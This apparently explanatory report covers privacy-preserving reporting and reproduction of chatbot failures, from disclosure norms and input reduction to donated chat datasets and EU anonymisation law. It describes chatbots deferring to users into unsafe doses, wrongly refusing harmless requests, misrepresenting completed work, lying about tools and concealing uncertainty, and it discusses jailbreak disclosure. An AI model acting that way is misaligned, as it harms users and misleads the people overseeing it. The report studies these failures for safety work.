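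The legal duties differ as well. HIPAA applies to health care providers, insurers, and companies that handle patient information for them. It generally doesn't apply when someone tells a consumer chatbot about their own health. HIPAA protects the fact that Tulloch takes lithium in his hospital record, but in his chat, any protection comes from the company's promises and other privacy laws. Quill's position is less clear, because a pharmacy is a health care provider and she may have violated HIPAA if she typed in enough to identify the boy.

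Reports of ordinary chatbot failures also lack an independent recipient by default, and go instead to the company that built the model. NASA's arrangement can work outside aviation, since the agency also collects confidential reports for the railway regulator. But a pilot reports partly to avoid a penalty for his or her own mistake. A chatbot user has usually done nothing wrong and gains nothing by reporting, while the developer, which has the transcript, may face a lawsuit for sharing it.

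## How do bug reports and security disclosures limit what they reveal?

Software companies have been receiving reports of their own failures for decades. Security researchers protect the public mainly by controlling who sees a report and when. When a program crashes on a user's private document, programmers also have ways to replace or shorten the document and still reproduce the crash. A chatbot developer would like to do the same with Marta Quill's transcript.

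### Coordinated disclosure

A researcher who finds a security flaw has to explain it to the company without also explaining it to attackers. The usual process is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* describes. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC divides the handling of a flaw into six phases, adapted from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111:

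1. A researcher discovers the flaw.
2. The researcher reports it to the company, or to a coordinator if necessary.
3. An analyst checks the report and decides how urgent it is.
4. The company develops and tests a fix.
5. The public learns about the flaw and the fix.
6. The fix goes onto the affected systems.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how companies should receive reports and publish advisories. The researcher and the company usually agree on a delay before publication, often 45 to 90 days, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw while users are still exposed to it. If the company does nothing, the researcher may publish anyway, which gives the company a reason to act.

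The researcher should demonstrate the flaw using as little data as possible. Someone who suspects that an online shop shows customers each other's invoices can create two accounts and try to read one account's invoices from the other, without opening a stranger's. Companies that pay for such reports, through programs called bug bounties, usually also require researchers who come across personal data to stop testing, tell the company, and not keep or share what they saw.

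This rule is awkward to apply to chatbots because the transcript is the evidence. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for a plumber and it gives what looks like a private person's phone number. The researcher could delete the number and send the time of the conversation so that the developer could find the original in its own records. The developer can also more easily check whether the number came from the training data or the model made it up, since the researcher could hardly find out without calling it.

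### AI flaw reports

Many AI companies have not adapted this process to AI. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of the companies it examined had disclosure policies that did not mention AI. Another 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. The companies focused mostly on technical vulnerabilities, although most actual incidents involved harmful content.

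*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had from 7 fields (on one of OpenAI's) to 53. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on.

Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it, and where the person was, since laws vary by place. Someone using Claude, for instance, may be on Anthropic's website or using another company's programming tool, with extended thinking on or off. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. This is a pity, because the location is the only one of these details that could help identify someone, and a country or state would usually be enough to work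 out which laws apply.

Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It shows reporters only the questions relevant to their case. They can download the finished report and send it themselves, so the system doesn't have to store it. If a flaw involves sexual images of children, which are illegal even to possess, the form does not accept the material and directs the reporter to the authorities.

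The form can also prepare one report for several developers, since a flaw in one model often affects others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, people often report a flaw to only one company. However, each extra recipient might identify the user, so a report meant for ten companies needs more careful editing than a report meant for one.

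Developers have adopted little of this so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but the demonstration version could deliver reports to only a few organisations when the team released it on 1 July 2026, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Legal protection for researchers has improved somewhat. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard promise for its customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that customers who adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research on their own systems.

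### Crash reports without the user's document

People who report a security flaw have usually written the input that demonstrates it themselves, but a word processor may crash while someone is writing a confidential contract. Crash reports have traditionally contained a copy of part of the computer's memory. That copy can include pieces of the person's work and still not be enough to reproduce the crash.

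In 2008 Castro, Costa and Martin, then at Microsoft Research, proposed a way round this in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy*. Their example is a web server that crashes when a customer requests a very long web address. The address contains the name of an embarrassing product, the customer's name and a credit card number, and the standard Windows XP crash report included all three. Their system instead works as follows:

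1. The computer where the crash happened replays it from a log of the input and records every instruction the program carries out.
2. Software lists each condition that the input had to meet for the program to take the same path to the crash. Here, the request must begin with "GET" and a space, and none of the next 21 characters can be a space or a line break.
3. A program called a solver finds a different input that meets all these conditions.
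4. The computer sends the new input to the software company.

In the example, the new input is "GET", a space and 21 empty characters. It crashes the server the same way but reveals nothing about the address except that it was long.

Castro and colleagues also measured how much a report reveals. If a fraction *α* of all possible inputs of the same length meet the conditions, the report reveals −log₂ *α* bits of information about the original. The first four characters are fixed, so each reveals all 8 of its bits. Each of the next 21 can take all but two of 256 possible values, so it reveals only about 0.0113 bits. The total is 4 × 8 + 21 × 0.0113, or about 32.2 bits. They intended to show users this figure before the users decided whether to send the report.

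The researchers tested the system on real crashes in five programs. The reports revealed at most 0.19% of the original input for Microsoft Word, under 2% for a database and an image library, and 5% and 12.2% for two web servers. Each report took less than 100 seconds to produce.

The percentages alone are not very informative. The Word document was 2.48 megabytes long, so 0.19% of it is about 4,700 characters, enough for a page or two of text. The report's contents are better evidence. Word's own text-recovery tool found 28,295 words in the original document, including its authors' names, but only three formatting terms in the substitute. The 12.2% also revealed less than the figure suggests, because it consisted of standard parts of a web request and the negative number that caused the crash.

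This method would fail on a language model. An ordinary program makes explicit decisions, such as whether a character is a space, and software can list them. A language model mixes every word of the conversation into long chains of arithmetic on decimal numbers. The 2008 system could not analyse that kind of arithmetic, so it kept the original characters whenever a condition depended on it. Given Quill's conversation, it would probably have sent the whole transcript.

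### Anonymised test data

Removing details can also stop programmers from finding failures. Companies often give outside testers a copy of a customer database, and in 2010 Mark Grechanik and colleagues measured how anonymising the data first affected the tests. They used k-anonymity, which makes each person's record look the same as at least *k* − 1 others, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges. With *k* = 7, the tests exercised less than 30% of the program's code, down from more than 70%. The slides *ICSE'12 TechBriefing SE Privacy* (2012) summarise the work as showing that popular anonymisation methods destroy the usefulness of testing.

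If a program treats customers over 90 differently but the anonymised data gives their age only as "65 and over", tests using that data won't reach the code that handles them. Grechanik and colleagues therefore suggested analysing the program to see which fields affect its decisions, and choosing what to anonymise accordingly. Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues (2024) applied five privacy techniques to data from 17 Android apps and studied how they affected the reproduction of 19 known bugs. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment for chatbots.

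### Cutting an input down

Programmers often shorten a failing input for convenience, since it is easier to find a fault in one line than in a thousand. In 1999 the Mozilla web browser project had more than 370 reports waiting for someone to do this, and offered a signed T-shirt to volunteers who shortened 20. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the job with an algorithm called *ddmin*:

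1. Cut the input into two pieces and test each piece alone. If one still causes the failure, keep it, discard the other and start again.
2. If neither does, cut the input into smaller pieces. Test each piece alone, then test the input with each piece removed in turn.
3. Whenever a smaller version still fails, continue with that version.
4. Stop when the pieces can't get any smaller and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

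The result is not always the shortest possible input, because the failure might still occur when two pieces are removed together, even if removing either one alone prevents it. For an input with *n* parts, the algorithm needs at most *n*² + 3*n* tests, or about 2 log₂ *n* if one part alone causes the failure. For a transcript with ten removable details, the maximum is 130 tests, or about 7 if a single detail causes the failure.

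One Mozilla user reported a crash after opening a search page, changing the margins, choosing a file name and printing. The software reduced 95 recorded mouse and keyboard actions to three in 82 tests: opening the print window, then pressing and releasing the mouse button on "Print". In another 57 tests, it cut the 896-line page to a single line. The process also removed the user's file name without anyone having to recognise it as private, because the algorithm removes anything that isn't needed to reproduce the failure.

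Test-case reduction has a big advantage over a privacy filter because it doesn't need to know in advance what might identify someone. But as Castro and colleagues point out, the reduced input contains the remaining details exactly as the user wrote them. If mentioning a rare disease triggers the failure, the reduced input will still include the disease's name.

### When the input fails only sometimes

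Zeller and Hildebrandt assumed that an input either always causes the failure or never does, but a chatbot might fail on only three of ten replays of the same input.

Engineers who test elevators and robots have the same problem. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts reduction to a simulated elevator system and a small wheeled robot, which can both behave differently each time they run the same test. The basic method runs each shortened test 30 times by default. It groups the failures by type and counts only those that match the original. It then compares the failure rates using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

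Thirty runs is a small sample for a failure that occurs 30% of the time. If the number of failures fell from nine to three, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 10% of cases, so a two-thirds drop would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Valle and colleagues also look at how much the odds of failure changed, which helps.

A faster version ran each shortened test once and repeated it 30 times only if the failure didn't appear. This would save less time with a chatbot that fails on 30% of replays, because even if the deleted detail was irrelevant, the first reply would be fine 70% of the time and the test would need the 30 repeats.

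The shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals because they left out events that added randomness. A shortened conversation, however, could easily reproduce a failure less reliably than the full one. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, models were more likely to mishandle suicidal messages when given more of the earlier conversation.

### Quill's town and her profession

Suppose an engineer replays Quill's conversation 100 times, and the chatbot gives in and doubles the dose in 30 of the replays. The engineer then runs 100 replays with Quill's town removed, and another 100 with the town restored and her profession removed.

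| Version | Failures in 100 replays | Change from the original | 95% range for the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | | |
| Town removed | 29 | −1 point | −14 to +12 points |
| Profession removed | 4 | −26 points | −36 to −16 points |

The range comes from the standard error of the difference between two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* replays:

SE = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

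For the town, the standard error is √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.71) / 100], or 6.4 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a difference of one point. For the profession, the standard error is 5.0 points and the difference is 26. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million experiments, according to Fisher's exact test.

The engineer can therefore delete the town. The record only needs to still show the failure, and a version that fails in 29 of 100 replays clearly does. The town may still have an effect, since the true rate could have fallen by as much as 14 points. Reliably detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 replays of each version.

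The profession has to stay or be replaced with something equivalent. The chatbot still gave in four times without it, so the failure doesn't strictly depend on it. But an outside researcher who replayed that version 20 times would have about a 44% chance of never seeing the failure, compared with less than 0.1% for the original.

The engineer might replace "pharmacist" with "health professional". If that version failed 27 times in 100, the engineer could use it and hide Quill a little better. Even "pharmacist" is much safer if the town is removed. The engineer would also have to remove the remark that hers is the only pharmacy, and then replay the final version, because two deletions that each preserve the failure may prevent it when combined.

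Testing many details this way creates two statistical problems. First, if ten details are all irrelevant and the engineer uses a 5% threshold for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to matter, assuming the tests are independent. The record would then keep a personal detail for no reason. Second, if each deletion lowers the failure rate by a few points, no single step may look significant, but the final version may hardly fail at all. The engineer should therefore compare each version with the original, not just the previous one.

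Replaying each version 100 times would take 13,000 replays in the worst case, where ten details require 130 tests. That is a lot for one complaint but not for a serious failure. For comparison, OpenAI has replayed about 1.3 million conversations to predict how its models would behave.

### Shortening prompts and conversations

Researchers have begun to use the algorithm on prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to the worked examples that people put in a prompt to show a model what they want. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to failure reports. It studies harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, such as "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", where the python process is a computer program. The software reduces this request to the single word "kill", which is enough to make the model refuse.

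Zhou and colleagues' method first removes whole sentences from a prompt, then single words, and uses a small model to judge whether each reply is a refusal. Across six models, finding the trigger took about 14 calls per prompt. To avoid random variation, they set the models to always choose the most likely next token. This keeps the number of calls low, but engineers could miss a failure that appears only under the settings real users have.

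They then rewrote only the trigger, for example changing "kill" to "terminate". On average, this stopped 86% of the wrongful refusals in one set of prompts and 52% in another, whose prompts were about twice as long. The triggers clearly mattered, but many of the longer prompts apparently contained more than one.

These prompts averaged only 8 and 18 words. Conversations are harder to shorten because the order and number of messages may help cause the failure. *TurnFlow* (2026) took conversations in which models consistently failed and put all the user's facts and requests into one message. Many of the failures disappeared. Condensing Quill's three objections into one paragraph might therefore protect her privacy but no longer reproduce the failure, even if it kept every fact.

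The chatbot's own replies matter too. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) introduces Turn Surgery, a method that changes one of the model's earlier replies and replays the user's later messages. An engineer could use it to replace the chatbot's hedged second answer to Quill with a firm one. If the chatbot then stopped giving in, the record would need to keep the hedged answer, in which the only personal detail about her is the dose.

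### Is it still the same failure?

A shortened input may fail for a different reason from the original. Zeller and Hildebrandt noticed this when they fed random characters to a program that formats documents. They cut one input from 1,000 characters to two. The two characters still crashed the program, but in a different place. When they required the crash to happen at the same point in the code, they had to keep 60 characters.

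A neural network has no comparable point in the code to check, and nobody can yet prove that two prompts make a model fail for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a shortened prompt may trigger a refusal through a different mechanism than the original. Even if every transcript of Quill's conversation ends with 160 milligrams twice a day, the chatbot might be deferring to her because of her profession in one version and misreading the hospital's letter in another.

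Engineers can look for supporting evidence, such as whether the chatbot gives the same explanation for changing its mind, although its explanation may not be the real cause. A more practical check is to replay the original transcript after fixing the failure in the shortened one. If the original still fails, the engineers have fixed a different problem. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses language models to translate and repair old business software, similarly tries to fix a program using the full failing input first. It shortens the input only in the last round, because shortening too early can lead to a fix that is too narrow. A developer that shares a shortened transcript should therefore keep the original for as long as its privacy rules allow.

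### Who can shorten a transcript?

Castro and colleagues' crash-report system runs on the computer where the crash happened, so the software company never receives the document. Quill can't do the same with a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers. To measure failure rates, someone must replay her conversation using the original model version and settings, which usually only the developer has. Shortening the transcript would protect her from contractors and outside researchers, but the developer would already have the full version.

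Software could do most of the replaying and grading without an engineer reading the original transcript, though somebody would still have to check that the grader recognises the failure. People who run an open model on their own computers could shorten a transcript before sending it to anyone. Outside researchers can also shorten prompts they wrote themselves, but their results may no longer hold after the developer updates the model.

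### When a good report is also a good attack

Quill's shortened transcript would be fairly safe to publish, since few people could do harm by persuading a chatbot to double a dose. Publishing a shortened jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, would be riskier because the words that reproduce the failure are also the attack. Test-case reduction would remove everything personal from the jailbreak but leave the shortest version that works, which is what an attacker wants. Ordinary software sometimes avoids this conflict. Castro and colleagues note that their substitute inputs would crash a program without containing the attacker's harmful code.

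The timing rules of coordinated disclosure therefore matter more for jailbreaks than removing names. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers should open public channels for jailbreak reports and explain how they judge severity. It says many channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements, which could stop a researcher from ever warning anyone else. For the longer term, it proposes an independent clearing house that would evaluate jailbreaks, pass them to every affected developer and coordinate publication.

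A fixed delay before publication may not suit AI models as well as it suits ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the crash is gone, but a developer that trains a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave it open to a slightly reworded one. Publishing the exact prompt after 90 days could therefore still help attackers. The developer could instead publish the type of failure, the affected versions and the failure rate, and give the working prompt only to people who need to test a fix.

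## Can donated or public conversations stand in for private ones?

Only the developer has Marta Quill's conversation, so outside researchers can't replay it. They can replay conversations that other people have agreed to share or have posted online, but people who share their chats may use chatbots differently from those who don't, and may run into different failures.

### Where the conversations come from

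Some people donate their whole chat history. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of ChatGPT conversations. Other projects pay donors. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a company recruited and reimbursed 2,626 Americans who shared their ChatGPT and Gemini histories.

WildChat's researchers instead ran their own chat service. From April 2023, they offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the website Hugging Face in exchange for permission to collect and publish the conversations. Users had to agree twice, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The researchers de-identified the transcripts before releasing them.

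A third source is the public link that many chatbots let users create for a conversation. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for such links and copied the linked conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They used the Presidio tool and their own rules to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details. They list ten languages that the filter covered, but the conversations are in 101 languages.

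| Collection | Conversations | Dates | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers panel | 3.4 million | July 2025 to June 2026 | Totals only |
| WildChat, first full release | 1,039,785 | April 2023 to May 2024 | De-identified transcripts |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | Transcripts after filtering |

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that a newer release of WildChat runs to July 2025. Rutgers has the most recent of the three collections, but it protects donors by never showing a conversation, so outsiders can't use it to confirm or reproduce a failure. ShareChat sometimes keeps evidence that a plain transcript lacks, such as the sources a chatbot cited or its visible reasoning. But it doesn't record the model version for Claude or Perplexity, so an engineer couldn't match a failure in either one to a particular release.

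### OpenAI's WildChat test

WildChat's conversations are old and mostly short, which gave good reason to doubt that they could predict how a recent model fails. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* by running OpenAI's Deployment Simulation on WildChat instead of private chats. They had five recent OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. Another model graded the replies for 19 of the kinds of failure tracked in the private study. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the failure rates with those in at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

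On average, the predictions were off by a factor of 3.6. If the prediction from WildChat was 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the true figure might be 36 or about 3. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11. The errors were nearly twice as large as when OpenAI replayed its own private conversations. Because the failure rates differed by a factor of up to about 10,000, predictions this rough can still separate common failures from rare ones, but they couldn't reliably show that a failure's rate had doubled.

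WildChat was also moderately good for comparing models. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models twice, by how often they failed on WildChat and by how often they failed in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. The old conversations also exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its search tool to do sums. It did this about as often on WildChat as in real use. A replay can reveal a new fault because the new model writes the reply, so the original conversation only has to supply a situation that triggers the fault.

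The substitute did much worse on six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll link to the work of AI agents:

- misrepresenting what work the model has completed
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

The errors for these six categories averaged about 37 times those for the others. A few very large misses probably account for much of that average, because 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. That would be impossible if most predictions for the six categories, which make up nearly a third of the 19, had been that far off. WildChat contains little that resembles agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real conversations came from ChatGPT, which people use for agentic work far less than they use Codex,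 OpenAI's coding agent, so WildChat might predict Codex's failures even less well.

An outsider would also have less access than OpenAI did. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold, although for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled. But they still ran the models inside the full system that serves ChatGPT's users, which an outsider can't do. Differences from the live system caused most of the largest errors in the private study, so an outsider's predictions could be considerably worse.

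Sheahan and Carroll worked under conditions closer to an outsider's when they compared 15 models from four companies. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to each model through its public programming interface, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked the models in the same order in 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

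This might mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as made-up facts largely determine both scores. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and might share the bias.

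### The AI Observatory

Outsiders can also use shared conversations to check what companies publish about their users. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions launched in August 2026. The project combines seven existing datasets that researchers had collected with users' consent. They contain 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own reports.

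The project found that applying the filter from Anthropic's economic reports to its own collection would drop 48% of the conversations, and that the dropped conversations held more sensitive content than the rest.

This filter selects conversations by whether they concern work, which makes sense in a report on the economy but isn't a privacy measure. Quill's conversation would probably pass because she was asking as a pharmacist, even though it describes a sick child. The harbour pilot Ewan Tulloch's question about his knee would probably be dropped, even if he had left out his name. The 48% therefore shows that statistics about work are a poor guide to AI failures in conversations about people's private lives, not that Anthropic is hiding sensitive chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* similarly points out that recent usage reports from AI companies don't mention erotic conversations, though the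 companies may have counted them under a broader heading.

The Observatory's collection is tiny compared with the samples of 250,000 that Anthropic gave its research partners, and it depends on who agreed to take part in seven earlier studies.

### What users agree to

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users in 2025 about when sharing their chats would be acceptable. Each person rated 30 short scenarios that varied at random in seven ways, including who received the chats, why, and whether the user had agreed. Only consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details made a clear difference. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a university or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was studying AI's risks or personalising adverts.

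The effects were small, however. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, a typical scenario with all three safeguards scored about 41 for appropriateness, and it would have scored about 34 without any of them. Researchers therefore can't assume that most people would be happy to share their chats once they have been asked and their names have been removed. Respondents also rated sharing they had only been told about almost the same as sharing they had agreed to in advance, but they clearly disliked not being told. The scenarios were imagined, and people might care more about the difference between being told and being asked for consent if the chats were their own.

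Public links involve the weakest form of consent. Someone who creates a link for a friend has technically published the conversation, but may not expect it to end up in a dataset. Tran and colleagues report that in August 2025 researchers found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results that users had shared inadvertently, some with passport numbers or medical records. An earlier public collection, ShareGPT, was withdrawn because it contained Social Security numbers and other personal details.

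Donation tools could make the choice clearer. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, discusses three:

- **A research interface run by the developer.** The user logs in and approves a transfer to a vetted researcher. The user can see what they are sharing and withdraw access later.
- **A data export.** The user downloads their history and passes it on. This needs less help from the developer, but people may hand over far more than they intended.
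- **A browser extension.** It copies what the user sees on the screen. The developer doesn't have to cooperate, but may redesign its site or threaten to sue.

Nicholas prefers the research interface, but the developer decides what data to release through it. A developer could, for instance, release a user's prompts without the model's replies, which would protect the company but make it impossible to see how the model had failed. Nicholas therefore recommends that neutral third parties help approve projects and that developers have no veto over what researchers publish. The recommendations also include legal protection for researchers who use browser extensions, because in 2021 Facebook shut down a similar project that collected political adverts.

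Donors can't consent for anyone else in their chats, although the report says that data donations "raise few privacy concerns" because users choose to share. The parents of the boy in Quill's conversation, for example, could hardly withdraw a record they didn't know existed. Even the donor may not realise how much a model could infer from their chat history. A donation tool could at least ask whether a conversation describes another person, and exclude it unless the donor says that person has agreed, but this would also exclude many failures involving children, patients and spouses.

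### Which failures go missing

People who share their chats differ from other users in easily measured ways, such as what they ask about. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that most conversations in WildChat's Australian subset were about work. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. The two studies cover different countries and years, but a gap that large suggests WildChat has too few personal conversations.

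For failures, what matters is whether a conversation that went wrong is more or less likely to be shared than one that went well. If it is *s* times as likely, then

odds of failure in the shared collection = *s* × odds of failure in all conversations.

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 fails. If people share failed conversations a fifth as often as others, about one in 5,000 shared conversations will be a failure. If they share failed conversations five times as often, about one in 200 will be. Collecting more conversations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias. Replaying the conversations with a new model avoids part of the problem, because the new replies haven't influenced anyone's decision to share. But the situations in which people need help most may still be missing.

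Donated and public conversations probably over-represent some failures and under-represent others. Embarrassing conversations are presumably under-represented in public links, since few people publish a chat about an affair. Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. WildChat's free service may also have attracted people who wanted to test its limits. Nicholas reports that when WildChat users tried a publicly known jailbreak, it worked 70% of the time. The two collections also cover different products and periods, so the difference in toxicity isn't purely an effect of how people share.

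An advantage of donating a whole history over using the thumbs-down button is that donors don't have to know which conversations went wrong. In the Rutgers University data, only 19% of political conversations contained a reaction to ChatGPT's answers, and users asked for evidence in 0.22%. A researcher with the full text could find errors donors never noticed, such as the wrong dose Quill received.

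Donors can only share chats that are still in their accounts. There is little evidence about which chats people delete, but they probably delete chats about sex, crime, illness or suicidal thoughts more often than chats about recipes. Temporary chats may never be saved to the history. Filtering can then remove most of what is donated. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after removing very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The transcripts also lacked the settings of the characters that users had created, so a reader can't tell whether a harmful reply came from the model's default behavior or from the character's instructions.

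The most harmful conversations can also be over-represented. The transcripts of delusional conversations came from people who said chatbots had harmed them, so they can show how such harm develops but not how common it is. They also leave out people who died or who still believe the delusion.

Researchers then remove more of the worst material. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded WildChat conversations labelled as adversarial or explicit before it sampled 100,000. That was reasonable for a study of everyday failures, but the rates it reports don't cover the excluded conversations. *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 publicly shared chats that its creators update weekly, keeps toxic replies because other public datasets often redact them. This partly offsets the researchers' filtering, but the collection still lacks conversations that users never made public.

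OpenAI's test doesn't establish how large these gaps are. The private sample in OpenAI's earlier Deployment Simulation study excluded temporary chats and chats from users who had opted out of training. If the WildChat test used a similar sample, the two sets of conversations may give similar results partly because both lack the same people. A developer could check by having software grade a random sample of all its conversations, including those of users who decline to donate, and publishing only the failure rates for donors and non-donors. Users who had opted out of training might reasonably object to this grading too, so the developer would need to tell them first.

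## Who may read a full transcript, and under what safeguards?

Donated and public chats leave out many failures, so engineers and researchers sometimes need private transcripts. The law partly determines whether they may read them, and European law can treat the same transcript differently depending on who holds it.

### When is a transcript anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about a person who has been or could be identified. It doesn't cover anonymous data, so a developer can freely share a transcript that is truly anonymous. On 7 July, the European Data Protection Board, which represents Europe's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which explains how to tell the difference. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to the Berliner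 Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin authority that helped lead the drafting.

Under the draft, a person is identified, even without a name, when they are distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

The EDPB proposes three tests. The last column applies them to Marta Quill's conversation about the boy's medicine, without her name and town.

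| Test | The data pass if | Quill's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a record | No record has a unique combination of details | Fails, unless another pharmacist in the collection asked about a similar boy |
| Linking it | Nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere | Fails if the boy's family has written about his illness online |
| Inferring from it | Nobody can use the data to learn something that affects a particular person and comes from that person's own record | Fails if a neighbour recognises the boy and learns which medicine he takes |

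Most long transcripts would probably fail the first test, because a more detailed record is more likely to be unique. When a transcript fails a test, the developer still has to check whether anyone could realistically use the unique record, the link or the inference to single out the person.

One way to apply the inference test is to compare what a reader could learn from the data with and without one person's record. Differential privacy is based on a similar idea. A report that chatbots often double the doses of children's medicines might lead someone to guess that Quill received a wrong answer. The report would still pass, because they could have made the same guess without her chat in the data.

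Several other parts of the draft make it hard to call a collection of chats anonymous. Developers may have to consider whether friends, colleagues, neighbours, rogue employees or criminals could identify someone, as well as whether the intended recipient could. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and it expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper. If one transcript in a collection of 1,000 is not anonymous, the developer must treat the whole collection as personal data unless it handles that transcript separately.

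A researcher's signed promise not to identify anyone is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. The European Data Protection Board says contracts should only supplement technical protections, and it doesn't treat a contract as equivalent to a legal ban.

### One transcript, three holders

The EDPB relies heavily on a 2025 ruling about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments and sent some of the comments to the audit firm Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen, the SRB first replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed,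 and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

The CJEU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The court decided three things:

- A person's opinion is information about that person, even if it concerns something else.
- Coded data is not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient can't realistically find out who wrote a comment, the comment may be anonymous for that recipient.
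- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting it could identify them. The SRB therefore had this duty whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The ruling concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR. Suppose an AI developer, a contractor and an outside researcher all hold a transcript from which software has removed the name.

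| Holder | Whose ability to identify the user counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own | Personal data, as long as it can link the text to the original or the account |
| A contractor rating replies for the developer | The developer's | Personal data, even if the contractor could identify nobody |
| A researcher who decides independently what to study | The researcher's, and that of anyone likely to receive the transcript from them | Possibly anonymous |

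The OpenAI contractors who reportedly read ChatGPT prompts without usernames would therefore still be handling personal data whenever the user is in Europe. The EDPB reasons that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

Researchers have more freedom as long as they keep the transcript to themselves. If a researcher is likely to publish it, Quill's neighbours could read it, and the transcript may be personal data for the researcher too. In every case, the developer must tell its users who will receive their data. It also needs a legal basis for removing the names, and a special exemption if the chats are about health.

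The EDPB also says companies should not call data "de-identified" if people in it can still be identified. Courts and companies have used that word for the transcripts in the largest known handover of chatbot conversations, although the handover took place under American law, which has different rules.

### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

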